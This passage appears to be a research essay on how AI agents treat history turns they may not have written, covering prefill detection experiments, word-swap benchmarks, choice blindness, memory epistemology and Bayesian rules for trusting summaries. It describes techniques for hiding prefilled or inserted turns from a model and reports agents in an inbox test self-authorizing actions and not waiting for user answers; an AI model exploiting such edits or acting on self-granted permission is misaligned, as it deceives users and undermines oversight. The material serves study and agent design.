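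1. The model receives the prompt "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". It picks a food, writes about it, and correctly reports that nobody prefilled its answer.
2. The researchers replace the stored results for the user's message with those from a prompt about haggis. They leave the answer alone.
3. The model now reports that its answer was prefilled.

The swap produced a false alarm in all eight subject areas the researchers tried, although the best moment for it varied. The reverse swap could hide a real prefill. The model noticed a prefilled answer about haggis until the researchers gave it the stored results that matched haggis. In the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99. The reverse swap lowered it to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

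The swap changed the model's verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was finished, just before the model began to assess it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it has to report the result, which might help explain why models in other tests so rarely mentioned foreign turns unprompted.

When a harness resends the history, the server computes these stored results from the text or reuses a computation on identical text. The results therefore reflect what the model would tend to say in reply to the user's message, and don't record what it did say. If another model's answer matches that tendency, this comparison gives no reason to disown it. If a summary has replaced the user's message, the model is missing one of the two things it needs to compare.

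Models also react to their own text in a way that doesn't reach their verdicts. G. and Lindsey measured *entropy*, the model's uncertainty about the next token. If *p* is the probability of each possible token, then

H = −Σ p ln p

Llama's median next-token entropy was 0.02 when it wrote its own chat replies, equivalent to choosing among about 1.02 equally likely tokens. On ordinary web text, the median was 1.74, or about 5.7 tokens. These texts differ in type as well as authorship, but the effect also appeared when five models answered the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was missing in models with about 2 billion parameters and in Llama before it was trained as an assistant.

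Surprise did not explain the model's answer about whether it wrote a text. When the researchers split their swap into a part related to surprise and entropy and a part unrelated to either, only the unrelated part changed the answer. A model's predictions can therefore show that a text is unfamiliar even if the model answers that it wrote it.

### Words swapped while the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) found a similar gap between predictions and reports by changing words while models were still writing. Nineteen open models answered simple factual questions, and each time one wrote "the", a program replaced it with a word such as "scarf" or "canoe" before the model continued. Each model completed 10,100 trials. A jury of three of the tested models judged whether each reply remarked on the odd word.

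The models flagged the word in 1% to 46% of replies. But fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been switched, and no model did so in more than 1.3%. Instead they invented innocent explanations. Asked how many days are in a week, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly, wrote "Rowboat", then apologized and said it had meant to say "That's all!". Others called the word their own joke or a typo in the user's question.

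Every model became more uncertain after the swaps, and its next words became less predictable. The size of this effect didn't match how often the models flagged replies. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise in surprise but flagged only 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B flagged 46%, though its surprise rose only about a third as much.

The test makes the switch unusually hard to explain, because the program also corrupts the explanation. One model that tried to name the replaced word wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern". A rise in surprise doesn't show that a model is monitoring itself, since a stray "scarf" would make a sentence harder to continue no matter who wrote it. The invented explanations are more informative, because they show that these models usually treated odd text attributed to them as a slip and almost never as interference.

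### Choice blindness in people

People can also defend choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and at most 26% when later reports were included.

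Most people explained the swapped choice as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as mentioning a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so some trace of the real decision remained. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

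More recent work suggests that many people notice and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version without card tricks and gave people five seconds to look at each swapped picture. In their main experiment, 41 people reported 56% of the swaps at once. When later told about the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped, they identified 84%. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't reported. Of the ten people who reported nothing during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

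Like these people, models report far more changes when asked directly than when left to comment on their own. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested both people and models on similar material. Fifty people chose the better of two AI replies and were sometimes asked to justify the rejected reply as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these swaps. Wu then had 15 models choose between replies and calmly told them that they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

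The models had an advantage over the people because their first answer was still in the context window. When Wu reduced that answer to a label with no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Four of the 15 models became significantly easier to mislead, while six still caught nearly every false claim. Some models therefore needed their earlier reasoning to catch the error, so a summary that kept "chose the Alba" but dropped the reasons could make them easier to mislead.

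Models differ from the people in these experiments in where the original choice is stored. The people could remember their decision independently of the photograph in front of them. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. Every run had the same transcript and left the model in the same state, so no particular choice existed afterward. The model's later answers were spread over the ten options. When the researchers wrote a choice into the context and labeled it secret, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

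If somebody replaces an agent's turn, the agent usually has no memory of the original to compare it with. It can still notice that the new turn is out of character or contradicts text that survived. Reasoning from the original turn could reveal such a contradiction, if the operator has kept it.

### What a verdict can tell an agent

The practical value of "me" and "not me" depends on how often a model gives each answer wrongly. Suppose one in ten turns in a history is foreign, and the agent performs as Opus 4.5 did on earlier turns, catching 9% of the foreign ones and never disowning its own. If it says "not me", the turn is very probably foreign. If it says "me", the chance that the turn is foreign falls only from 10% to

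(0.1 × 0.91) / (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.2%

so the answer is almost worthless as reassurance. The reverse can happen with a model that disowns too much. If it rejected 95% of foreign turns and 85% of its own, "not me" would raise the chance from 10% to only about 11%. An operator who wants to use these answers has to measure both rates on the agent's own kind of work, with the exact question the agent will face.

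In the hotel example, the inserted claim to have checked the reviews isn't written in an odd style and contradicts only an earlier guess, so the agent would probably accept it as its own. The agent would do better to check the history for the search that the claim implies. The history contains a hotel search but no search for reviews, which any reader could notice without recognizing anyone's style.

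Self-attribution can't show that a turn is accurate or complete. An agent could recognize its own model's style in the bad hotel summary and still be wrong about the booking.

A simpler way to tell an agent who wrote a turn is for the harness to label it. Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma that such a label can also keep the agent from favoring the turn as its own.

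## How far to believe a summary of one's own past

An agent that recognizes its own style in a summary still has to decide how much of the summary to believe. It usually can't check the summary against its record of what happened, because the summary has replaced that record. Philosophers and economists have studied a similar problem in people who know they have forgotten something. An agent can use their work to estimate how likely a summary is to have left out an instruction, and to decide when to ask the user.

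### Revising beliefs after forgetting

Bayesian theories treat belief as a matter of degree, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard rule for revising these degrees is *conditionalization*. As Hedden explains in *Time-Slice Rationality*, a person who learns E should then believe H to the degree that they previously believed H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Suppose an agent thinks that 40% of hotels in central Lisbon are noisy, but that 80% of those with a late bar are. When it learns that the Hotel Alba has a late bar, it should become 80% confident that the Alba is noisy.

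The rule works well while evidence accumulates, but it makes no allowance for losing evidence. If P₀(H) = 1, then P₀(H and E) is the same as P₀(E), so

P₁(H) = P₀(H and E) / P₀(E) = 1

no matter what E is. Anyone who is certain of something has to stay certain forever.

William Talbott gave a counterexample to conditionalization in *Two Principles of Bayesian Epistemology* (1991). Someone who has just eaten spaghetti for dinner is certain of it. A year later they have forgotten that evening and know only that they eat spaghetti about one night in ten. They should now be about 10% confident that they had it on that date, but conditionalization requires them to still be certain.

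Frank Arntzenius described a relevant case in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003). A fair coin decides whether a traveler goes to Shangri-La through the mountains (heads) or by sea (tails). Travelers who come by sea have their memories replaced at the gate with false memories of the mountains. A traveler who gets heads is certain of the route while walking through the mountains. On arrival, the traveler should be only 50% confident of having come that way, despite having forgotten nothing and having genuine memories, because either journey would leave the same memories. An agent that knows its operator sometimes inserts convincing turns has a similar reason to doubt even the genuine ones.

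Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, proposed a rule that also covers lost certainties. Let L be everything the person was certain of at an earlier time *t* but not at a later time *u*, and let G be everything they became certain of in between. Then

Pᵤ(H | L) = Pₜ(H | G)

If the person has lost nothing, this is ordinary conditionalization. Smith (2013) gives an example with a die in *Quitting Certainties*, a review of Titelbaum's book of the same name. Before the roll, the chance of a six is 1/6. The person sees a six and becomes certain of it, then forgets the result within a year. They then have the same relevant certainties as before the roll, so their confidence in a six should return to 1/6.

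The hotel agent can reason in the same way. At turn 5, it became certain that the user didn't want it to book yet, but it lost that certainty when the conversation was summarized. It should start from what it would have expected before the conversation, based only on how often users tell it to wait, and then update on what it knows now, including that the summary doesn't mention an instruction to wait.

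Smith objects that people usually forget gradually. As soon as the person is slightly less than certain about the six, Titelbaum's rule seems to require their confidence to drop to 1/6, unless they are still certain of something else that supports the memory. This is less of a problem for agents, because compaction removes text all at once.

*Person moments make sense of anthropics* holds that conditionalizing on evidence is enough to handle cases like Arntzenius's. Part of the disagreement is about which beliefs to start from. A traveler who starts from their beliefs before the coin toss, and conditionalizes only on the evidence they have in Shangri-La, ends up with a credence of 1/2. This may be the more natural description of an agent that rereads its whole context at each step.

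### Memory, diaries and testimony

These rules help with beliefs the agent has lost, but the agent also has to decide how far to trust what the summary contains. This depends partly on whether reading a summary is more like remembering something or hearing about it from another person.

The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that memory preserves whatever justified a belief in the first place, so someone on line 40 of a proof can rely on line 3 without proving it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes his argument that "Any reasoning in time must rely on memory". Many supporters of preservation add that memory can't improve a belief, which one of them sums up as "garbage in, garbage out". On this view, the agent's belief that the Alba is quiet began as a guess and would still be a guess after compaction, even though the summary left out that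 nobody had checked reviews.

That may be the right way to judge the belief, but the agent can't act on it, because it no longer knows that it was guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related problem, in which someone forgets their evidence for a belief and later learns that the evidence was worthless. If the agent learns that the search tool was returning old prices that day, it should doubt the 132-euro price. But the summary omits that the price came from the tool, so the agent has little reason to connect the two.

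Burge's view also depends on memory preserving content, and critics reply that people partly reconstruct what they remember. *Is Memory Preservation?* agrees with Burge that people may rely on memory without first proving it reliable, but disputes that memory simply preserves content. *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation* defends Burge by proposing a mechanism for preserving content, based on how one thought can refer back to another. For agents, the nearest equivalent of this mechanism is a link to the original message. A summary is new text written by a model, so the critics' objection applies more strongly to summaries than to human memory.

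On the opposing view, memory is a kind of testimony from an earlier self. Barnett calls this the *diary model* and argues against it in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015). In his main example, a detective concludes from clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and reports this to the chief of police without going over the clues. Whether the detective's belief is justified depends on the clues. The chief doesn't know them and has to rely on evidence that the detective is reliable. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case and finds an old diary with Plum's name in it. Barnett argues that the detective is now in the chief's position.

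To show why testimony differs from memory, Barnett compares three cases:

- **Two sources.** Sherlock, who is reliable, tells you one thing, and Clouseau, who isn't, tells you another. You have no evidence about which of them is more reliable. It would be irrational to believe one and not the other, so your two beliefs must be equally justified.
- **Two beliefs.** You formed one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday you still have both sets of reasons stored in memory. The beliefs can be unequally justified, because you are in a position to give up the bad one.
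- **Two diary entries.** You once recorded both beliefs in a diary, along with your reasons, and then forgot everything. You now read the two conclusions but not the reasons. This is like hearing from Sherlock and Clouseau, even though you wrote both entries.

Like the diary, the hotel summary presents the price and the quietness as equally certain, although the price came from a search result and the quietness was a guess. Unless an agent knows that prices tend to come from searches and descriptions from impressions, it has no reason to trust one more than the other.

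According to Barnett, memory normally keeps a belief together with the reasons for it, while a diary gives its reader a new belief for a new reason, which is that the diary contains it. By this standard, the raw transcript is closer to memory than the summary is, because the agent can still base its belief on the search result itself. A saved transcript that the agent hasn't opened doesn't support its belief, just as, in Barnett's account, clues on unread pages of the diary don't justify the detective's belief, however easy they are to look up.

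Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it as others rely on memory. Their example is Otto, who has memory loss and looks up a museum's address in his notebook. Barnett doubts this but accepts that, if they are right, Otto's notebook should count as memory. An agent relies on its summary at least as heavily as Otto relies on his notebook. But in Barnett's version of the example, the notebook also records where the address came from. Even if a summary were part of the agent's mind, it couldn't preserve reasons it doesn't contain.

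### Whether memory can add anything

In *Memory as a generative epistemic source* (2005), Jennifer Lackey argues that memory can make a belief justified for the first time, not just preserve justification it already had. In one of her cases, which *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019) also discusses, someone sees a detail while attending to something else. They form no belief about it at the time, but later remember it and form one.

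The bar at the Alba, which the agent overlooked in the search result, is a similar case. If the summarizer had noticed and mentioned the bar, the agent would have had good reason to believe something it had never believed. Critics of Lackey reply that the information was already stored, so remembering only made use of it. Their reply matters for the theory of memory, but the agent would know about the bar either way.

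In another of her cases, someone has good evidence for a belief but also a misleading reason to doubt it, and then forgets the reason to doubt. A summary could similarly help an agent by dropping a mistaken warning, but dropping a correct warning would look the same to the agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes an argument that forgetting details can make a belief more reliable. "The Alba costs less than 150 euros" is more likely to be true than "The Alba costs 132 euros", because it would still be true after a small price change. The argument works only when shortening a claim weakens it, so it doesn't apply to cutting a caveat such as "I have not checked reviews", which makes the remaining claim stronger. Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, accept that memory can generate justification, but only under rather demanding conditions.

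### Whether one's past self has special authority

Hedden argues that what a person ought to believe now depends on their present state of mind, and that they should treat their own past opinions the same way as other people's.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a teleporter that scans a traveler in New York, destroys the original body and creates identical copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveler. Hedden points out that we can work out what the copies should believe from their present evidence, without settling that question. The example is less fanciful for agents, since Woolford and Suzuki froze one coding session and resumed it dozens of times, and each copy had an equal claim to the session's history.

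*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* criticizes this view, arguing that the most promising attempts to replace rules for changing one's mind with rules for what to believe at a single moment don't succeed, although it sketches another. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a principle for forgetting, roughly that someone who has lost information should defer to what they believed when they still had it. Hedden could accept much of this advice, but would say that the earlier self deserves deference because it had more evidence, just as a better-informed stranger would deserve it.

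The table applies each position to the hotel summary, depending on where it came from.

| View | The agent's own model wrote it | Another model wrote it | It followed an operator's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory preserves justification (Burge) | The original reasons still count, if the content survived | The same, if testimony can also pass on reasons | The same for what it includes, but no help with what it omits |
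| Memory is testimony (the diary model) | Trust it as far as this model's summaries have been accurate | Trust it as far as the other model's have been | Trust it as far as summaries with these instructions have been |
| Memory can add justification (Lackey) | It may contain something the agent overlooked | The same, and a different model may notice different things | The same, if the instructions leave room for it |
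| The past self has no special authority (Hedden) | No extra trust for being the agent's own | The same standard | The same standard, with the instructions as further evidence |

In *Preserving Reasons*, Longworth (2021) defends the idea that a listener can come to believe something for the speaker's reasons. If Longworth is right, an agent could inherit another model's reasons, good or bad, and would have no way to tell which it had.

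The agent should therefore treat every summary as testimony. Barnett's objections to the diary model don't count against this, because they concern human memory and he agrees that a real diary is testimony. Which model wrote the summary is still evidence of its quality. In Chen's tests, agents broke far fewer policies after reading GLM-5.1's summaries than after reading DeepSeek's, whichever model was acting as the agent. It is much weaker evidence that the summarizer and the agent share a model name, since the agent's own model may write the summary without access to the agent's reasoning, as in Woolford and Suzuki's session.

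### What it means if the summary doesn't mention a rule

An agent can interpret the summary using what it knows about how the summarizer usually writes. Let *p* be the probability, before the agent reads the summary, that the user gave a certain rule and hasn't withdrawn it. Let *r* be retention, the probability that the summary includes such a rule if there is one. Assume for now that the summarizer never invents rules.

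The summary can lack the rule for two reasons. Either the user gave the rule and the summarizer dropped it, which has probability p(1 − r), or there was no rule, which has probability 1 − p. Dividing the first probability by the total gives

P(rule | summary silent) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose half of all users who ask for a hotel say they want to approve the booking, so p = 0.5. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, a quarter of the summaries kept the user's instruction, which gives r = 0.25. If the summary doesn't mention the rule, the probability that the user gave it is still 0.43, so the agent learns very little from the omission. With r = 0.9, the probability falls to 0.09.

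The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that a rule exists start at p to 1 − p, and a summary that doesn't mention one multiplies them by 1 − r. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Probability before reading the summary | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

Retention depends on the kind of rule and when the user gave it, so a single figure for each summarizer is only a starting point. In one setup, Wang and colleagues found that retention ranged from 36% for the first user message to 80% for the last. With p = 0.5, those rates would make the probability of a missing rule 0.39 for the first message and 0.17 for the last.

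### When to ask

Suppose that acting against the rule would do harm worth H, and that asking the user costs c. If q is the probability from the formula, acting without asking has an expected cost of qH. The agent should ask first when

qH > c

Suppose asking costs 5 euros, counting the user's time and any risk from the delay, such as the room selling out. The next table uses p = 0.5 and three invented booking policies.

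| If the user had said not to book | Expected harm with r = 0.25 | Expected harm with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No refund, so the user loses 264 euros | 113 euros, so ask | 24 euros, so ask |
| The hotel charges 30 euros to cancel | 13 euros, so ask | 2.70 euros, so book |
| Canceling is free but takes time worth 6 euros | 2.60 euros, so book | 0.55 euros, so book |

The quality of the summarizer affects the decision only in the middle row. For the non-refundable booking, the summarizer would have to keep more than 98% of such instructions before the agent could reasonably proceed without asking. The figures for harm are too low if they leave out the user's loss of trust in an agent that ignored a plain instruction.

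Asking helps only if the agent waits for the answer, which it didn't always do in the inbox test. Too many questions can also annoy users, who may start approving everything without reading. The agent can ask fewer by covering several possible rules in one question, such as "Is there anything you wanted me to check before I book?" If the harness has saved the raw transcript, searching it for the user's messages often takes less effort than asking and may answer the question.

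### Invented rules and repeated summaries

Summarizers can also invent rules that nobody gave. If *f* is the probability that a summary contains a certain rule when there was none, then

P(rule | summary includes it) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose half of users give a certain rule, and a summary includes it 25% of the time when they did and 5% of the time when they did not. If the rule appears in a summary, the probability that the user gave it is 0.83. If only one user in ten gives such a rule, that probability drops to 0.36, and the rule is more likely invented than real. An unusual instruction therefore needs stronger evidence than a common one.

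Allowing for invented rules barely changes the probability that a rule existed when the summary doesn't mention it. The term 1 − p in the silent-summary formula becomes (1 − p)(1 − f), which raises the probability in the first example only from 0.43 to 0.44.

An agent may read a summary that a model wrote from an earlier summary. Suppose the first summarizer keeps 25% of the rules it receives and the second keeps 90%. If neither summary contains an instruction to wait, the agent might treat the two omissions as independent evidence and multiply the odds that the instruction was given by 0.75 and then by 0.1. With p = 0.5, it would get a probability of 7%.

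The correct answer is 43%, because the second summarizer never saw the original conversation. If the first summary lacks a rule, the second will lack it too, whether or not the user gave it. If the agent can read only the second summary, the chance that a rule survives both rounds is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the answer becomes 44%. Likewise, "The Alba is quiet" gains no support from appearing in a second summary or a memory note based on the first. Wittgenstein compared this kind of mistake to buying extra copies of a newspaper to check that its report was true.

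A separate extractor that reads the user's original messages provides new evidence. If it catches 88% of such rules and its misses are unrelated to the summarizer's, finding none lowers the probability from 43% to about 8%. But both may miss the same rules, especially those that don't look like instructions, which would make the second check less informative. Two summaries of the same transcript by the same model have this problem too, because the model may drop the same kind of rule both times.

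### Writers with a motive

So far, the summarizer has lost rules by accident. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole studied people who have a reason to forget.

In their model, a person may receive bad news about their own ability, such as a poor grade, before having to decide whether to attempt something difficult. The person knows that when they decide, they will give too much weight to the immediate effort and may give up too easily. More confidence would help, so the earlier self has a reason to make the bad news harder to recall, perhaps by throwing away the graded paper.

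The later self knows that it tends to forget bad news, and it allows for this. If *p* is the probability that bad news arrived and *r* the probability of recalling it, the later self's calculation is the same as the silent-summary formula. The model adds that the earlier self chooses *r*, so the later self has to infer that choice. Depending on the benefits and drawbacks, the person may settle into honesty, denial or something in between, and more than one of these can be stable.

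The later self is therefore not fooled on average. If the earlier self always suppresses bad news, then r = 0 and the person can learn nothing from having no bad memories. Suppression also hurts people who never received any bad news, because they can't be fully confident that there was none.

A summarizer can have a similar slant unintentionally. If a developer rewards an agent for completed bookings, training may favor summaries that leave out instructions to wait. An operator who earns a commission may write summary instructions with the same effect. The agent should then use a lower r for rules that could prevent or delay the reward. A summarizer might keep 90% of rules in general but only 30% of those that delay a purchase. In the hotel example, lowering r from 90% to 30% raises the probability that the summary omitted a rule from 9% to 41%.

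As long as r is right, it doesn't matter for a single decision whether the summarizer dropped the rule by accident or because of an incentive. The cause matters over time, because an operator with a motive may respond to whatever the agent checks. If the agent starts to look for missing rules about payment, the operator could instead weaken them, for example by changing "don't book yet" to "prefers to confirm bookings", so that the rule still appears to be present.

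### Memories of limited size

Even an honest summarizer can't keep everything. In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), the economist Andrea Wilson worked out how to make the best use of a very small memory.

In her model, a person receives a long series of clues about which of two possibilities is true, without knowing when they will have to decide. They can't store the clues. They remember only which of a fixed number of memory states they are in, something like a dial with five positions from "almost certainly noisy" to "almost certainly quiet". Each clue can move the dial, according to rules the person chooses in advance.

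When the series is likely to be long, the best rules have a person at either end position ignore most contrary evidence and move only occasionally, after a strong clue. This apparent stubbornness is useful because any long series will contain some misleading clues by chance. If each of them moved the dial, its final position would depend too much on the last few clues. The drawback is that early evidence can have a lasting effect, and two people who receive the same clues in a different order can reach different conclusions.

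A summary can hold far more than a five-position dial, but its writer still has to discard most of the evidence. If "The Alba is quiet" has survived five summaries, there may still have been evidence against it, because even a well-designed summarizer might have ignored a few weak complaints about noise.

In Wilson's model, a person has one decision to make and stores only what helps with it. This suggests that an agent's summarizer should favor information that could change a later action, especially if that action could do serious harm. For example, "don't book yet" should take priority over the hotel's address, which the agent can look up again.

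### When the agent doesn't know the summarizer's habits

One objection to this method is that a precise formula could give an agent false confidence if the agent makes up the inputs. An agent rarely knows r, knows even less about the motives of whoever designed the summary prompt, and may not know which model wrote the summary.

The agent doesn't need to know r exactly. It can use the average if its uncertainty about r is independent of whether the user gave the rule. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.9. The average is 0.575, and with p = 0.5, the probability that the user gave a rule the summary left out is 0.30. Calculating the probability separately for each r gives 0.43 and 0.09, which average 0.26. The correct figure is slightly higher because the rule's absence from the summary is some evidence that the summarizer is a poor one.

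Even if the agent doesn't know r, it can limit the probability that there was a rule. As long as summarizers invent rules less often than they keep real ones, a rule's absence from the summary can't make it more likely than it was before, so the probability can't exceed p. If pH is less than c, the agent can act without asking, however bad the summarizer is. But the harm can be so large, as with the nonrefundable booking, that acting without asking is safe only if the summarizer is nearly perfect.

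Operators can measure r by planting known instructions in test conversations and counting how many survive summarization. They can then put the result in each summary's label, or have the harness do the calculation and tell the agent when to ask. The test conversations need to be about as long as the real ones and contain similar kinds of instructions.

Choosing p may be the harder problem. With r = 0.25, changing p from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the probability of a missing rule from 8% to 87%. An operator with enough past conversations can count how often users asked to approve a booking first. An agent without such data has to guess, and its guess may reflect what its training rewarded more than what users want.

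An operator can still mislead the agent by supplying a false value for r. If the agent has reason to suspect this, it can set r to 0 and rely on p alone. For the non-refundable booking, it should then still ask, unless it thinks fewer than about 2% of users would have told it to wait.

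## How to act on promises and permissions in turns one did not write

An agent that has decided how far to trust its record must still decide what the record commits it to. Suppose the hotel agent finds this assistant turn in its history: "The Alba has a room for 132 euros a night. I'll compare two more hotels before I book. I'll email you the result by six. You said I could spend up to 300 euros. I think the Alba is the best option so far." The agent can't tell whether its own model, the operator's program or the user wrote the turn.

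The sentences contain, in order, a fact, a plan, a promise, a permission and a view. Who wrote the sentence matters a great deal for some of these and hardly at all for others.

### Five things in one turn

Who typed the price doesn't affect whether it is correct. Knowing the author helps the agent judge how likely it is to be correct, but a new search would show whether it is.

The plan to compare two more hotels doesn't bind the agent, because nobody has a right to that comparison. The agent still has some reason to continue with it, because whoever made the plan may have had evidence that is no longer in the history, as happened in Woolford and Suzuki's coding session. But a plan can also pass on a weaker model's mistakes, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did better with no account of Luna's work.

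A promise is different because the user may act on it. Someone who expects an email by six may stop looking for hotels, or put off answering a friend who wants to come along. Breaking the promise harms them equally whether the agent's model or the operator's program wrote it, and they had no way of knowing which did. The agent should therefore treat the promise as binding unless the user releases the agent from it or keeping it would mean doing something harmful. If the agent can't keep the promise, it should say so while the user still has time to make other arrangements.

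A promise also counts only if someone received it. Operators sometimes start a history with invented exchanges to demonstrate a style, and no user has read the promises in those. But a user who read "I'll email you the result by six" still expects the email even if the operator later cut that turn. When a user says "but you promised," the agent should check the raw transcript, if it can, before denying the promise.

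An assistant turn can't give the permission to spend 300 euros. The money belongs to the user, so the permission has to come from the user. "You said I could" is at best a report that the user gave permission. If such a report were enough, an agent could authorize anything by first writing that somebody had agreed, much as one agent did in Wang and colleagues' inbox test.

The agent can drop the view that the Alba is best if the evidence doesn't support it. To avoid the bias toward its own answers that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma, the agent should judge the Alba as if a stranger had recommended it. It should tell the user if it changes its mind, because the user may still be relying on the old recommendation.

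### Quasi-memory

In *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker answered an old objection to the theory that memory makes someone the same person over time. People can remember only their own experiences, the objection goes, so memory already presupposes the identity it is supposed to explain. Shoemaker proposed *quasi-memory*, which is like memory but leaves open whose past it is. In the version that Derek Parfit gives in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if

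1. they seem to remember having it,
2. somebody did have it, and
3. the apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way.

In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memories into Jane's brain, and Jane then seems to remember being in Venice. She would be wrong to conclude that she had been there, but she can still learn from the memory what Paul saw.

An agent can read its history in the same way. "I have now checked the reviews" becomes "something acting in this role checked the reviews". The operator's inserted turn about noise at the Alba is then accurate, because a program did read the reviews and produced the sentence as a result. The agent goes wrong only if it adds that it read them itself. "I have booked your room" fails the second condition if nobody made a booking. Asking what event, if any, a sentence came from is more useful than asking "did I write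 this?", which could miss the problem because the agent's own model might have written the same false sentence.

Parfit also argued that identity isn't what matters in survival, partly because a person could in principle divide into two people who each continue the original's mental life. A harness can divide an agent this way by copying a session. If the session contained a promise to book a room and three copies each kept it, they would book three rooms. The harness has to assign the job to one of them, since working out which copy is the real author wouldn't help.

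Agents are a poor fit for Parfit's further suggestion that a commitment might weaken as a person's psychological connections to their earlier self weaken. If it were true of agents, an operator could weaken any promise by compacting the conversation that contained it. The user relies on the promise just as much after the compaction, which is a good reason to base the obligation on that reliance instead of the agent's continuity.

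### The case for authorship

John Locke called "person" a forensic term, used to assign responsibility for actions, and he thought people answer only for actions their own consciousness extends to. On a view like this, an agent can't be bound by a promise somebody else wrote.

There is a good argument for applying this to promises. A promise binds people because they chose to make it. If anyone with database access could create obligations for an agent by typing "I promise", those obligations would have nothing to do with the agent's choices, and an intruder could create any number of them.

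Blame also depends on who wrote the turn. If the operator's program writes a false booking confirmation and the agent apologizes for lying, the user will blame the agent, and perhaps nobody will fix the program.

Other critics doubt that a memory makes sense without its owner. Marya Schechtman argued in 1990 that a memory such as Paul's depends on the rest of Paul's life, so Jane would either misunderstand it or mistake herself for Paul. Some of what an agent inherits has this problem, such as a note to "do it the same way as last time", but prices and deadlines mostly don't.

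These arguments show that the agent isn't to blame for the promise, but it still has a duty to act. Suppose a new employee takes over a client who was carelessly promised delivery by Friday. The employee isn't at fault for the promise but still has to deliver by Friday or call the client. It would be absurd to tell the client that the promise lapsed because someone else made it. An agent that inherits "I'll email you the result by six" is in much the same position. The agent was speaking for the operator, so the promise was never really the agent's alone.

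### Apparent authority

Under the legal doctrine of *apparent authority*, a business may have to honor what someone says on its behalf, even if it didn't authorize the statement, when the business's own words or conduct gave the other party good reason to believe that the person could speak for it. Lawyers call the business the principal and the speaker its agent. When an AI agent makes a promise to a user, the operator is the closest equivalent to the principal.

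A hotel usually has to honor a room rate its desk clerk quoted, even if a private memo forbade the clerk to offer it. An operator that presents an AI agent to the public is in a similar position, and its users can't see which turns the agent's model wrote. Even a promise an intruder wrote might give a user a claim against the operator if it arrived through the operator's own app, though the agent did nothing wrong.

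The doctrine applies only when the other party's belief traces back to something the principal said or did, so a clerk can't acquire authority merely by claiming to have it. For much the same reason, an AI agent can't get permission from its own turn. A user who edits the agent's reply to read "I'll refund the whole stay" and then demands the refund can hardly have relied on anything the operator said or did.

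When the agent books a room, the user becomes the principal and the hotel becomes the outsider. If the user has led the hotel to believe that the agent books for them, they may have to pay 264 euros even if they told the agent "don't book yet", because the hotel never heard that instruction. The agent therefore has to settle whether it has permission to book before it contacts the hotel.

Courts can also reach similar results on other legal grounds. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly answered a question about bereavement fares. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law varies between countries, but if an operator may have to pay for promises made in its agent's name, the agent has a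 practical reason to take them seriously.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives each instruction an authority level so that a model can decide what to do when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI calls this system the chain of command. Assistant messages, like tool results, have no authority in it, so the sentence "You said I could spend up to 300 euros" in an assistant turn can't override anything the user has said.

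An agent can't ignore its earlier turns just because they have no authority. A promise has force because the user relied on it, and the agent can honor it without treating the turn as an instruction.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, explains more about whom to listen to. It distinguishes Claude's *principals* (Anthropic, operators and users) from everything else Claude reads. Instructions in documents, search results and tool results count only as information, as do the outputs of other copies of Claude working under its direction. A text therefore has no authority merely because another copy of Claude wrote it, which suggests that an earlier assistant turn shouldn't have any either.

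The constitution has no passage on prefilled or edited assistant turns. It mentions that operators "could inject text into the conversation" but doesn't say how Claude should treat text an operator inserts under Claude's name.

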